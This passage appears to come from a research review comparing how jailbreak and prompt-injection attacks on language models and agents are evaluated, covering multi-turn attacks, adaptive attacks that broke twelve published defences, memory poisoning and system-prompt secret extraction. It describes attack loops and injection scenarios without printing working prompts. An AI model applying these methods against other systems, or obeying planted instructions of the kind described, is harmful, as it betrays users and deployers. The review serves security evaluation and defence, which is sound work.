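*Not All Turns Matter* tests the effect of earlier turns more directly. Its researchers took successful attack conversations, deleted one earlier turn, kept the attacker's last message the same and had the target generate its last reply again. The new reply was safe in 47.1% of cases, so the deleted turn seemed necessary, but the attack still worked in the other 52.9%. When they did the same with failed conversations, the attack succeeded in 5.9% of cases.

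This is probably the best available evidence that history matters, since the last message is identical in both conditions. But the 47.1% includes an unknown number of attacks that would have failed the second time even with the history intact. Generating a new reply without deleting anything would show how many. The test can also underestimate the effect of the history. If two turns supply the same useful context, deleting either one alone makes no difference, so both look redundant even though the attack needs one of them.

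### How much the attacker gains from reading replies

In the tests described earlier, feedback added surprisingly little to single-turn attacks. *SEMA-Auto* allows a similar check for conversations, because it compares two trained attackers that both hold real conversations with the target. SEMA, an earlier attack by several of the same researchers, writes all seven messages in advance. SEMA-Auto reads each reply before writing the next message and decides when to stop.

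| Average over five models, HarmBench | SEMA (scripted) | SEMA-Auto (adaptive) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last reply counts | 67.4% | 82.2% | 14.7 points |
| A success at any turn counts | 83.8% | 88.8% | 5.0 points |

About two thirds of the advantage disappears when the scripted attacker also gets credit for successes before the last turn. Reading the replies therefore seems to help the attacker more by showing it when to stop than by improving its messages. The second row somewhat favors SEMA, because the judge reads seven replies to SEMA's messages and usually fewer to SEMA-Auto's. The two attackers were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of feedback.

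After training directly against GPT-6 Astra, SEMA succeeded on 26.4% of HarmBench goals against that model and SEMA-Auto on 38.4%, counting only the last reply. Crescendo, without any such training, succeeded on 3.8%. A conversation that ignores the target's replies can therefore succeed far more often than one that responds to them, if its attacker is better.

An attacker can also use feedback and repeated attempts without continuing a single conversation. *SRTJ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that turns each success into a short general rule, such as a tone or a format to use. For a new goal, a logic solver picks a set of compatible rules, excluding combinations that have already failed. A language model then writes a message that follows the rules. If the message fails, the attacker records the failure and tries again in a new conversation.

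| Target | SRTJ (single-turn) | ActorBreaker | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 84.5% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.0% | 85.5% | 62.0% |

SRTJ beat both multi-turn attacks on three of the four models. Li and colleagues describe it as needing only a single interaction, but the procedure keeps sending messages until one works or the budget runs out, and its success generally rose over the first four or five rounds of collecting rules. The result shows that an attacker with enough attempts and feedback can reach very high success rates on these older models without any conversation history. It doesn't show that single-turn attacks are stronger in general, partly because Li and colleagues copied the figures for the other attacks from the ActorBreaker paper and used a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, as their own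 attacker.

### Five conversations under equal conditions

All of these comparisons suffer from differences in budgets or judges. *MT-JailBench*, from May 2026, measures how much such differences matter. It splits every multi-turn attack into five modules:

- the evaluation function, which decides whether a reply counts as a success
- the attack strategy, which is the general plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics
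- prompt generation, which writes the actual messages
- prompt refinement, which rewrites a message that failed
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop

The researchers rebuilt Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door and X-Teaming from these modules and ran them on 159 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. They tested a generous budget, which followed each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, and a limited one, which allowed every attack at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

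The researchers also used three judges. The two from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door give a yes or no, while the one from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming scores replies from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored each attack with its own judge, then counted only the successes on which all three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 depended heavily on these choices.

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, all judges | Limited budget, all judges |
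|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks last in the first column and second in the last column. Chain of Attack looks more than three times as good as Crescendo under its own conditions, but clearly worse when both are tested under the same conditions.

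The budget made ActorBreaker, X-Teaming and Chain of Attack less successful because they rely on starting over. The first two can switch to a new plan, and Chain of Attack can keep backtracking. Crescendo's results hardly changed on any of the four models, so it evidently gets most of its successes within ten exchanges.

The judges mattered even more for some attacks. On GPT-4o, with the generous budget, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. The judge that came with Foot-in-the-Door must have accepted many replies that the others rejected. Requiring agreement also discards some real successes. If each judge independently detects 90% of them, all three together detect only 73%. But that can't explain a drop this large, because Crescendo lost only 9 points on the same model, from 74.2% to 64.8%.

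With both controls in place, Crescendo did best on three of the four targets, achieving 67.3% of the goals on GPT-4o, 63.5% on Llama 3 70B and 45.9% on Llama 3 8B. X-Teaming came second on these three and first on GPT-5, where it achieved 11 more of the 159 goals than the next-best attack.

The researchers then replaced one module of Crescendo at a time. Using another attack's prompt generator lowered the success rate substantially, while changing refinement or flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming are the only two of the five attacks that use the previous reply to generate each message, which suggests that feedback helps. But their messages could be better for other reasons, and replacing the whole generator changes every aspect of the messages, not just their use of feedback.

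In another experiment, which tested repeated attempts, random variation worked about as well as planned variety. Crescendo has no pool of plans like X-Teaming's and relies on chance to vary its conversations. When both used the same refinement and flow control, Crescendo's messages reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming's eventually caught up.

CrescendoX combines Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. It beat both attacks on 19 of 21 models, according to the judge that scores from 1 to 5. This is good evidence that breaking attacks into their components helps researchers understand why they work.

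But *MT-JailBench* compares multi-turn attacks only with each other. It doesn't test PAIR, Best-of-N or a plain request tried ten times, so it can't show whether multi-turn attacks work better than single-message ones. Its results do give us reason to be cautious about studies that claim to show this. Switching judges changed Foot-in-the-Door's score on GPT-4o by 69 points, more than the 51 points Reddy and colleagues gained by going from one turn to five.

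### An experiment to separate attempts, feedback and history

None of these studies varied the three factors one at a time, although doing so would need only one attacker model, one set of goals, one judge and a fixed budget of K messages, used in four ways.

| Condition | Attacker reads the replies | Target sees the earlier exchange | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate first messages | No | No | R₀₀ |
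| Refinement in new conversations | Yes | No | R₁₀ |
| Scripted conversation | No | Yes | R₀₁ |
| Adaptive conversation | Yes | Yes | R₁₁ |

A single message, with success rate R₁, serves as the baseline. The gain from a full conversation then splits into four parts:

- attempts: R₀₀ − R₁
- feedback: R₁₀ − R₀₀
- history: R₀₁ − R₀₀
- feedback and history together, beyond their separate effects: R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀

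These add up to R₁₁ − R₁. For AutoAdv's attack, they would split the 51 points among the possible causes. The combined part could well be large, because Crescendo uses feedback to build on the target's earlier responses.

The judge has to read every reply in all four conditions, and a success at any point has to count. Otherwise an attacker that can't see the replies is penalized for continuing after it has succeeded. Refused messages that the attacker deletes from the conversation must also count towards K.

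A remaining difficulty is that the attacker would write different messages in each condition. An attacker that expects a conversation will open with something harmless, which wastes an attempt if the target forgets it. The history effect in the table therefore includes a change in how the attacker writes.

A second step can keep the message fixed and change only the history. The tester resends the last message of each adaptive conversation, whether or not it succeeded, with the real history, with no history, and with an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length. Each version needs several replies to average out the luck that affects the test in *Not All Turns Matter*. In the shop example, the last message asks for "the same note" with the gap filled in, which means nothing without the note. The tester would have to rewrite such messages to make sense alone and use the new wording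 in all three versions. If the real history works much better than the unrelated one, its content matters. If both work equally well and better than no history, length alone is enough.

The experiment also needs more than one run. With a single run on each of HarmBench's 159 goals, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between two equally good attacks with success rates near 50%. Ten runs of ten messages per goal, in all four conditions, would take at most 63,600 messages per target. That is far below the limit for Best-of-N, which is 10,000 variations for each of the same 159 goals, or about 1.6 million in total.

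## Fixed and adaptive prompt injection

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has mostly written to the target and read its replies. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in a web page, email or file that someone else's agent later reads. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools to take actions such as searching an inbox or sending a message. Suppose the online shop's assistant also sorts the shop's email every morning. An attacker could send an email telling it to reply with the staff discount code. But the owner starts the task, and the assistant reads that email along with forty others and sends its summary to the owner, so the attacker never sees a refusal and can't argue with it.

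### State and feedback without a conversation

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, treat an agent's next action as depending on everything in the task so far. Slightly simplified,

aₜ = M(s, u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's task, each a is an action by the agent and each o is what its tools returned. The attacker typically controls only part of one o. That part stays in the history, so an email the assistant reads at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 10.

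A static attacker still writes the injected text in advance. An adaptive attacker plants a text, watches what the agent does and revises the text for the next attempt. The agent usually starts that attempt with a new task and a clean history, so the strategy is dynamic rather than multi-turn, even if the agent takes twenty steps per task. The nearest equivalent of a multi-turn attack would be several planted texts that the agent reads in order.

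A real attacker may get very little feedback. If no discount code arrives, the attacker may not know whether the assistant ignored the email, a filter removed it, or the owner hasn't run the assistant yet. An attacker who can get a copy of the same product can practise on that instead. Experiments usually provide much more feedback than someone attacking the shop would get.

Judging also changes, because there are now two tasks. An agent that stops work whenever an email looks odd would have an ASR of 0% but be useless to the shop. Testers therefore also report utility, the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes. Some also require the attacker to keep the user from noticing the hijacking. In a contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), 464 people attacked 13 models under this requirement (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).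 Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, and would presumably have been higher without it.

### Memory as a way in

Some agents save notes for later tasks, and planted text that gets into those notes remains there after the original task ends. The security company Reco therefore tests memory as a separate route of attack. It puts each model into a realistic situation with a system prompt, tools, stored memory and a half-finished conversation, and then attacks it through a user message, a tool output or the memory.

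Starting with a poisoned memory shows whether the agent acts on a bad note, but not whether an attacker could get the note saved. A full attack needs both. Suppose a planted email has a 5% chance of getting its note saved, and the assistant acts on the note in 10% of later tasks. The chance of harm in the next task is only 0.5%. Over the next 20 tasks, if they are independent, it is

0.05 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 4.4%.

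A test that wipes the memory before every task would report 0%. The shop's owner would have to delete the note as well as the email, since the attack no longer needs the email.

### AgentDojo's fixed templates

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates agents using tools in four settings: Slack (a workplace chat service), an office workspace, travel booking and banking. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task, and a program checks which the agent completed. For example, the user asks who is coming to an event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email a friendly greeting to a stranger.

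The attacks that come with AgentDojo are static. The best known puts the injection task into a fixed template that presents it as an important instruction, much as a jailbreak template surrounds a request, and uses the same wording against every model and defence.

The environment doesn't have to be static. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* describes a similar setup, in which emails and documents contain placeholders. When a tool returns an email or document, the attacker can replace its placeholders with any text. A tester can therefore change only the attack and keep the same tasks and checks, as researchers later did with AgentDojo in adaptive tests.

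### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Many developers of defences had tested them only on fixed attacks like these, or on general-purpose attack algorithms with small budgets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests are nearly worthless as evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence first. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, reported attacks in October 2025 on 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

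All its attacks follow a loop of four steps:

1. Propose some candidate attacks.
2. Score them by running them against the defended target.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method or the pool of candidates, and start again.

PAIR and GCG also fit this description. What was new was mainly the effort that went into fitting the loop to each defence. Nasr and colleagues used four families of attacker:

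- **Gradients.** They ran GCG against one defence, and consider such methods still unreliable for language models.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model made five tries per session, seeing the target's output and a score after each. The program ran 32 sessions per sample and adjusted the attacker's weights. The attacker also got the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
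- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight candidates at a time, for up to 800 queries. Another model scored each result from 1 to 10, as in TAP.
- **People.** More than 500 took part in an online contest.

The results were as follows.

| Defence | What it does | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
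| RPO | Adds a safety prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | 90% or more each |
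| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 95% |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. MELON did somewhat better than the others when the attacker didn't know how it worked, with 76% of attacks succeeding. Once the attacker knew, it soon found texts that appeared harmless in the second run.

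Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not comparable across defences, because they tested each defence on that defence's own benchmark, with whichever attack seemed most likely to work. PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98% therefore don't show that PIGuard is the better defence. The two figures also measure different things, since PIGuard defends against prompt injection and RPO against jailbreaks.

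### Behind the jump from 1% to 95%

The most quoted result is that the attack success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attack to above 95% with a search-based attack. The 1% figure depends on the model, since it comes from combining Spotlighting with a model already trained with MetaSecAlign to resist injections. The next table compares two ordinary commercial models on the same subset of AgentDojo.

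| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

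On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static template. On GPT-5 Mini, the static test gave 0% in every row, including the one without a defence, so it can't distinguish between the systems. The success rates from search ranged from 47% to 81%, so "above 95%" doesn't hold for every model, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates.

As with jailbreaks, query budgets explain part of the gap, since the static attack gets one template and the search gets up to 800 queries. Against Gemini without a defence, the median successful search took 13 queries. At eight candidates per round, that is about the second round, so the attacker had little time to learn from feedback. On GPT-5 Mini the medians were between 38 and 110 queries, which allowed more time for learning. The study did not test unrevised candidates, so how much feedback helped beyond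 the extra attempts is unknown. The defences were still breached, whether or not the attacker learned from earlier attempts.

Some of the defences also reduce the number of user tasks the agent completes. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the share of tasks completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard lowered that share by only 2 points but stopped very few attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

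The 12 broken defences don't represent everything a developer could build, because the study left out a promising kind, "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL. In these systems, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, so planted text can't add an action. The attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But these systems only suit tasks that the agent can plan without reading untrusted text, which excludes a request like "do whatever this email asks".

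### The human contest

The contest had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, and participants beat every challenge. They wrote text for the agent to come across and watched its reasoning and tool calls as it worked, so they saw far more than the shop's attacker would. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, to encourage participants to keep shortening attacks that worked.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. These results probably mean that a good human attacker and a good automated one were about equal in 2025, and that a crowd was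 much better than either.

Nasr and colleagues ran each contest scenario with and without its defence, and in 17 of 30 comparisons a larger share of submissions succeeded *with* the defence. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 29% to 44%. The defences probably did not make the agents that much weaker. The scoring rewarded people for submitting shorter versions of an attack that already worked, so a few keen participants could raise the rate considerably. The success rate in a contest like this therefore depends on the participants' habits as well as the target.

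### Smaller gaps on smaller models

In 2026, He and colleagues repeated the comparison on small open models, with no defence and with seven defences, most of which Nasr and colleagues had also tested. For each defence, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign looked strongest in the static test, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded up to 50% of the time.

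These gaps are less reliable than they look. The static figures come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from only 40, which He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 were easier to attack, some of the 20-point gap comes from the choice of cases rather than from adaptation. Taking the best of six attacks also favours lucky results, especially with only 40 cases, where each one shifts the result by 2.5 points. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have resolved the difference in samples with little extra work.

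Their explanation for the gap is still convincing. All the defences they tested check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker writes that text. If a detector has learned to spot commands, the attacker can phrase the same request as a remark about what the team agreed that morning. They instead train the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's task, which the attacker can't rewrite. Under the six adaptive attacks, average success was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other, which match 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials. These are the developers' own figures for a new defence, and the developers of the 12 defences above also reported good figures at first.

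### Nine ways to guard a secret

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a case very similar to the shop's discount code. They put three secrets in a system prompt, and an attacker model tried to extract them by writing to the target directly. Because the injection was direct, the attacker could read every reply. In each round it sent ten messages, kept the five best and rewrote them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the target, with its built-in safety filters off.

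They tried nine configurations, one of them without any defence, and sent over 20,000 attacks. After 25 rounds, no defended configuration had revealed all three secrets in one reply. With up to 500 rounds, every single defence except output filtering reached a near-complete leak:

| Defence | Round of the near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
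| Marking user input as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filtering | None in 500 rounds |

A tester who stopped at round 25 would have been much too optimistic. The ranking in the table is less certain, because each result appears to come from a single campaign, and a message can succeed early or late by chance.

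The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, and no message can override it. Deep and colleagues tested it in three 500-round runs alone and three combined with the other defences, and found no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

This result has a serious limitation because the judge, like the filter, looked for exact pieces of the system prompt. Any leak the judge could detect was therefore one that the filter would normally have blocked. A secret spelled backwards or written in base64 would have passed both, and Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both can miss encoded or reworded leaks. The zero shows that the filter blocked exact matches, but secrets may still have leaked in other forms.

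Another configuration also protected the secrets by Deep and colleagues' own measure. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so these leaks were fragments such as the assistant's name. Deep and colleagues work mainly for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

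Their simplest advice, which doesn't depend on any of this, is to keep secrets out of the prompt. The shop's checkout can verify a staff code without the assistant having access to it.

### Current results by number of attempts

Developers now often report prompt injection results for several attempt limits. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) uses a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from the security company Gray Swan. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt works.

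| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen (4.1% after 15 attempts), and no attack worked when it used tools directly. Its overall figures are based on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs.

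This is a large improvement in a year. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 for what was then one of the most resistant models, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A rate of only 63% after 100 attempts suggests that the weakness was concentrated in some of the scenarios. Success also depends on the setting. SuperAlign's summary of Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 gives no successes in 200 attempts on coding tasks, but a success rate of nearly 80% after 200 attempts when the model operated a desktop without extra safeguards.

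The September table reports a static test by the definitions used here. Its attacks are very good, and people developed them by trial and error in contests, but the benchmark replays them from a finished collection. Fifteen attempts means fifteen prewritten texts, and nobody revised them after seeing how Fable 5.1 behaved.

Anthropic reports that models used in the contests usually do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to them, so it leaves those models out. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every model in the table faced attacks written for other models. NIST, the US standards agency, adds that attacks developed on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A very robust new model would therefore show a low attack success rate on this benchmark even if a determined attacker could break it.

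Opus 5's results show how much the collection of attacks matters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against the model after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were on during the test, but it found that this made little difference to robustness, so the new material is the likelier cause. The Decoder article also reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

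Gray Swan keeps its test items private and continues to replace them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* was already using version 2.0 of the injection benchmark on 2 December 2026. The tracker also reports a November contest, not limited to injections, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8% of the messages succeeded, and about three quarters of the participants never succeeded. The most resistant model listed, GPT-6.1 Terra, still failed on 0.3% of attempts.

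### The case for fixed tests

Static attacks require little compute, which matters even more when the target is an agent. Sending one template to 420 AgentDojo cases takes 420 agent runs, while a search with up to 800 queries per case could take 336,000. He and colleagues cut their adaptive test to 40 cases for this reason. A small team could run the fixed test every week but might never be able to run the search.

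Fixed attacks are also useful because they can be repeated exactly. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs of the same search, so if an agent does worse against a search after an update, the attacker may just have been luckier. Fixed attacks rule out that explanation because they are the same before and after the update.

This is how developers catch regressions, where safeguards get worse in a new version. *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, a blog post about Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that attackers found a working injection within 100 attempts 9.6% of the time, up from 6.0% for Opus 4.7. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's score on a set of known attacks fell from 0.998 to 0.963 between two models, which means that failures rose from about 2 to 37 in 1,000. An adaptive attack that succeeds 95% of the time on both versions would not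 have revealed either change.

Updating the attacks makes it harder to compare scores across versions of an agent, because a change in score could come from the new texts. A tester who replaces part of the collection should run the old and new versions of the agent on both the original and the updated collection at least once.

### What a low static score establishes

If none of n fixed attacks succeeds, the success rate for *similar* attacks is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, assuming the n cases are a random sample. This upper bound is 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios and just under 4% for GPT-5 Mini's 0% on 80 AgentDojo cases.

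The search then succeeded on 75% of those cases. Both figures can be right, because the bound covers the template that the tester used, while the search could use any other text. Testing more cases with the same template would lower the bound without bringing it closer to the search result. A low static score therefore can't show that a defence will hold against someone who studies it, nor can it rank systems that all score 0%.

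A 0% success rate for fixed injections shows that known attacks are unlikely to work if people copy them unchanged, which has some value for a shop whose likely attackers are bored customers. Before relying on this result, the tester should check that the agent completed its own tasks and read the planted text, because an agent that never opened the email containing that text would also score 0%.

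A high static score is much easier to interpret than a low one. If an old template from a public benchmark works on 30% of cases, as it did on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is enough to show that the agent is unsafe without running an adaptive attack.

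## The same models under single-turn and multi-turn attack

Cisco, which sells AI security software, has published two studies that test the same models against single-turn and multi-turn attacks. People often cite them as evidence that multi-turn attacks are more dangerous. The attack success rates are real measurements, but the single-turn and multi-turn tests in each study differ in more than the number of turns.

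### Eight open-weight models in 2025

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. For the single-turn half, they drew 1,024 attack prompts at random from a private database and sent each one once, with no follow-up. For the multi-turn half, they wrote 96 malicious goals and had an attacker model pursue each with five strategies:

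- Crescendo
- splitting the request into harmless parts and putting the answers together
- role-play
- ambiguous or misleading context
- reframing a request that the target has refused

The conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
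| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

The abstract describes the increase as two to ten times, but the paper's own figures give 1.7 to 8.5.

Chang and colleagues think the gaps reflect the developers' priorities. They argue that Meta and Alibaba leave much of the safety work to whoever deploys Llama and Qwen, while Google focused more on alignment. Gemma's result is weak evidence for this. The model has only a billion parameters, far fewer than any other in the test, so it may simply fail to follow a long conversation or to produce anything harmful enough to count. Its single-turn rate was also above the average of 13.1%, which would be odd if its safety training were unusually good.

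Each conversation also had more chances to succeed than a single prompt. At the average single-turn rate, five independent prompts would succeed at least once 50% of the time, and ten would 75% of the time. The multi-turn average was 64%. Prompts aimed at the same goal aren't independent, so repetition would achieve less, but it could still account for a good part of the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn rates. The goals also differ, because nobody matched the 96 multi-turn goals to the 1,024 single-turn prompts.

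GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the early ChatGPT era, both wrote and scored the multi-turn attacks, which adds more uncertainty to the results. A weak attacker would make the targets look safer than they are, and a weak judge could make them look safer or less safe. The paper gives no error rates.

It isn't clear how Chang and colleagues calculated their multi-turn percentages. They write that a conversation succeeds if it achieves the malicious goal, and 96 goals would give 96 Crescendo conversations. But they report 92.69% for Crescendo against Mistral, a percentage that requires at least 219 cases. Either they counted something smaller than a conversation, or they averaged other percentages.

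### Closed models in 2026

The second study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 14 closed models, one of them in two modes, for a total of 15 configurations. Each received 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks. The table shows nine of the 15. As a rough yardstick, its last column gives the chance that at least one of five independent single-turn prompts would succeed.

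| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Five single-turn prompts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 75% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10% |
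| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 88% |

Under multi-turn attack, GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's rose fourfold, while all three of Amazon's Nova models became much harder to attack. Conley and Chang conclude that a single-turn score doesn't predict how well a model will resist attack over several turns, which is clearly true in this data.

But the Nova results show that the study doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. With the same goals and the best available attacks, a multi-turn rate can't be lower than a single-turn one. Nova Lite's was 35 points lower, so either Cisco's multi-turn attacker was poorly suited to these models or the single-turn and multi-turn tests measured different things. Either could also be true of GPT-5.4, even though its multi-turn rate was higher.

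The goals seem to differ between the two halves. Success rates were highest for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice in the single-turn half, and for murder, human exploitation and forest exploitation in the multi-turn half. Cisco's researchers also chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, so the test is demanding but reveals little about how well a typical attack would do.

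The units are harder to determine. Conley and Chang count prompts in the single-turn half and "attacks" in the multi-turn half, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Perhaps every turn counts as an attack. GPT-5.4's 24.7% would then be about 1.2 successes per conversation, which could mean that every attack succeeded in a quarter of the conversations or that one attack succeeded in nearly all of them. Alternatively, an attack may be one strategy's complete try at a goal, and a "conversation" may group the tries at that goal. The numbers fit this as well, since each model had about 97 conversations, close to the 96 goals of 2025, and most cells in the breakdown by content hold five attacks, one for each strategy. Under either interpretation, a persistent attacker would probably eventually achieve a larger share of the goals than the published rate suggests.

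The yardstick in the table makes sense only if each attack is a complete try, and it assumes five messages per try. Under those assumptions, repetition alone would roughly reproduce the multi-turn rates of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok without reasoning. The multi-turn rates of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 are 10 to 12 points above the yardstick, so conversation may have made attacks on those two models more effective, unless their multi-turn goals were easier.

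Nobody can check from the published study whether the attacks were judged correctly. Conley and Chang used the success labels already in Cisco's data without reviewing them, and they leave the reliability of those labels and the mix of human and automated review outside the study's scope. They disclose this and most of the study's other limits, including the very small numbers behind some of their breakdowns.

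Comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons between the single-turn and multi-turn results. According to the news site DIGIT, Cisco tested every model with the same software and the same banks of prompts. Grok without reasoning looks far weaker under multi-turn attack than the Claude models, whose attack success rates all fell between 11% and 16%. Differences of two or three points within that range mean little.

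The study tested Grok with and without reasoning, in which the model works through the request in writing before it answers. Reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about half, from 88.3% to 43.5%, and that of single-turn attacks by less than a third. A company that pays to use Grok could lose much of this protection by switching to the faster mode without reasoning, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

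### The ranking of strategies

In the 2026 study, Crescendo had the lowest average success rate of the five strategies (20.0%) and role-play had the highest (29.9%). In the 2025 study, however, role-play had the lowest average success rate across the eight open models (61.7%), compared with 63.7% for Crescendo and 65.7% for ambiguous context. In *MT-JailBench*, which compared attacks under equal conditions, Crescendo beat four other multi-turn attacks on three of four targets.

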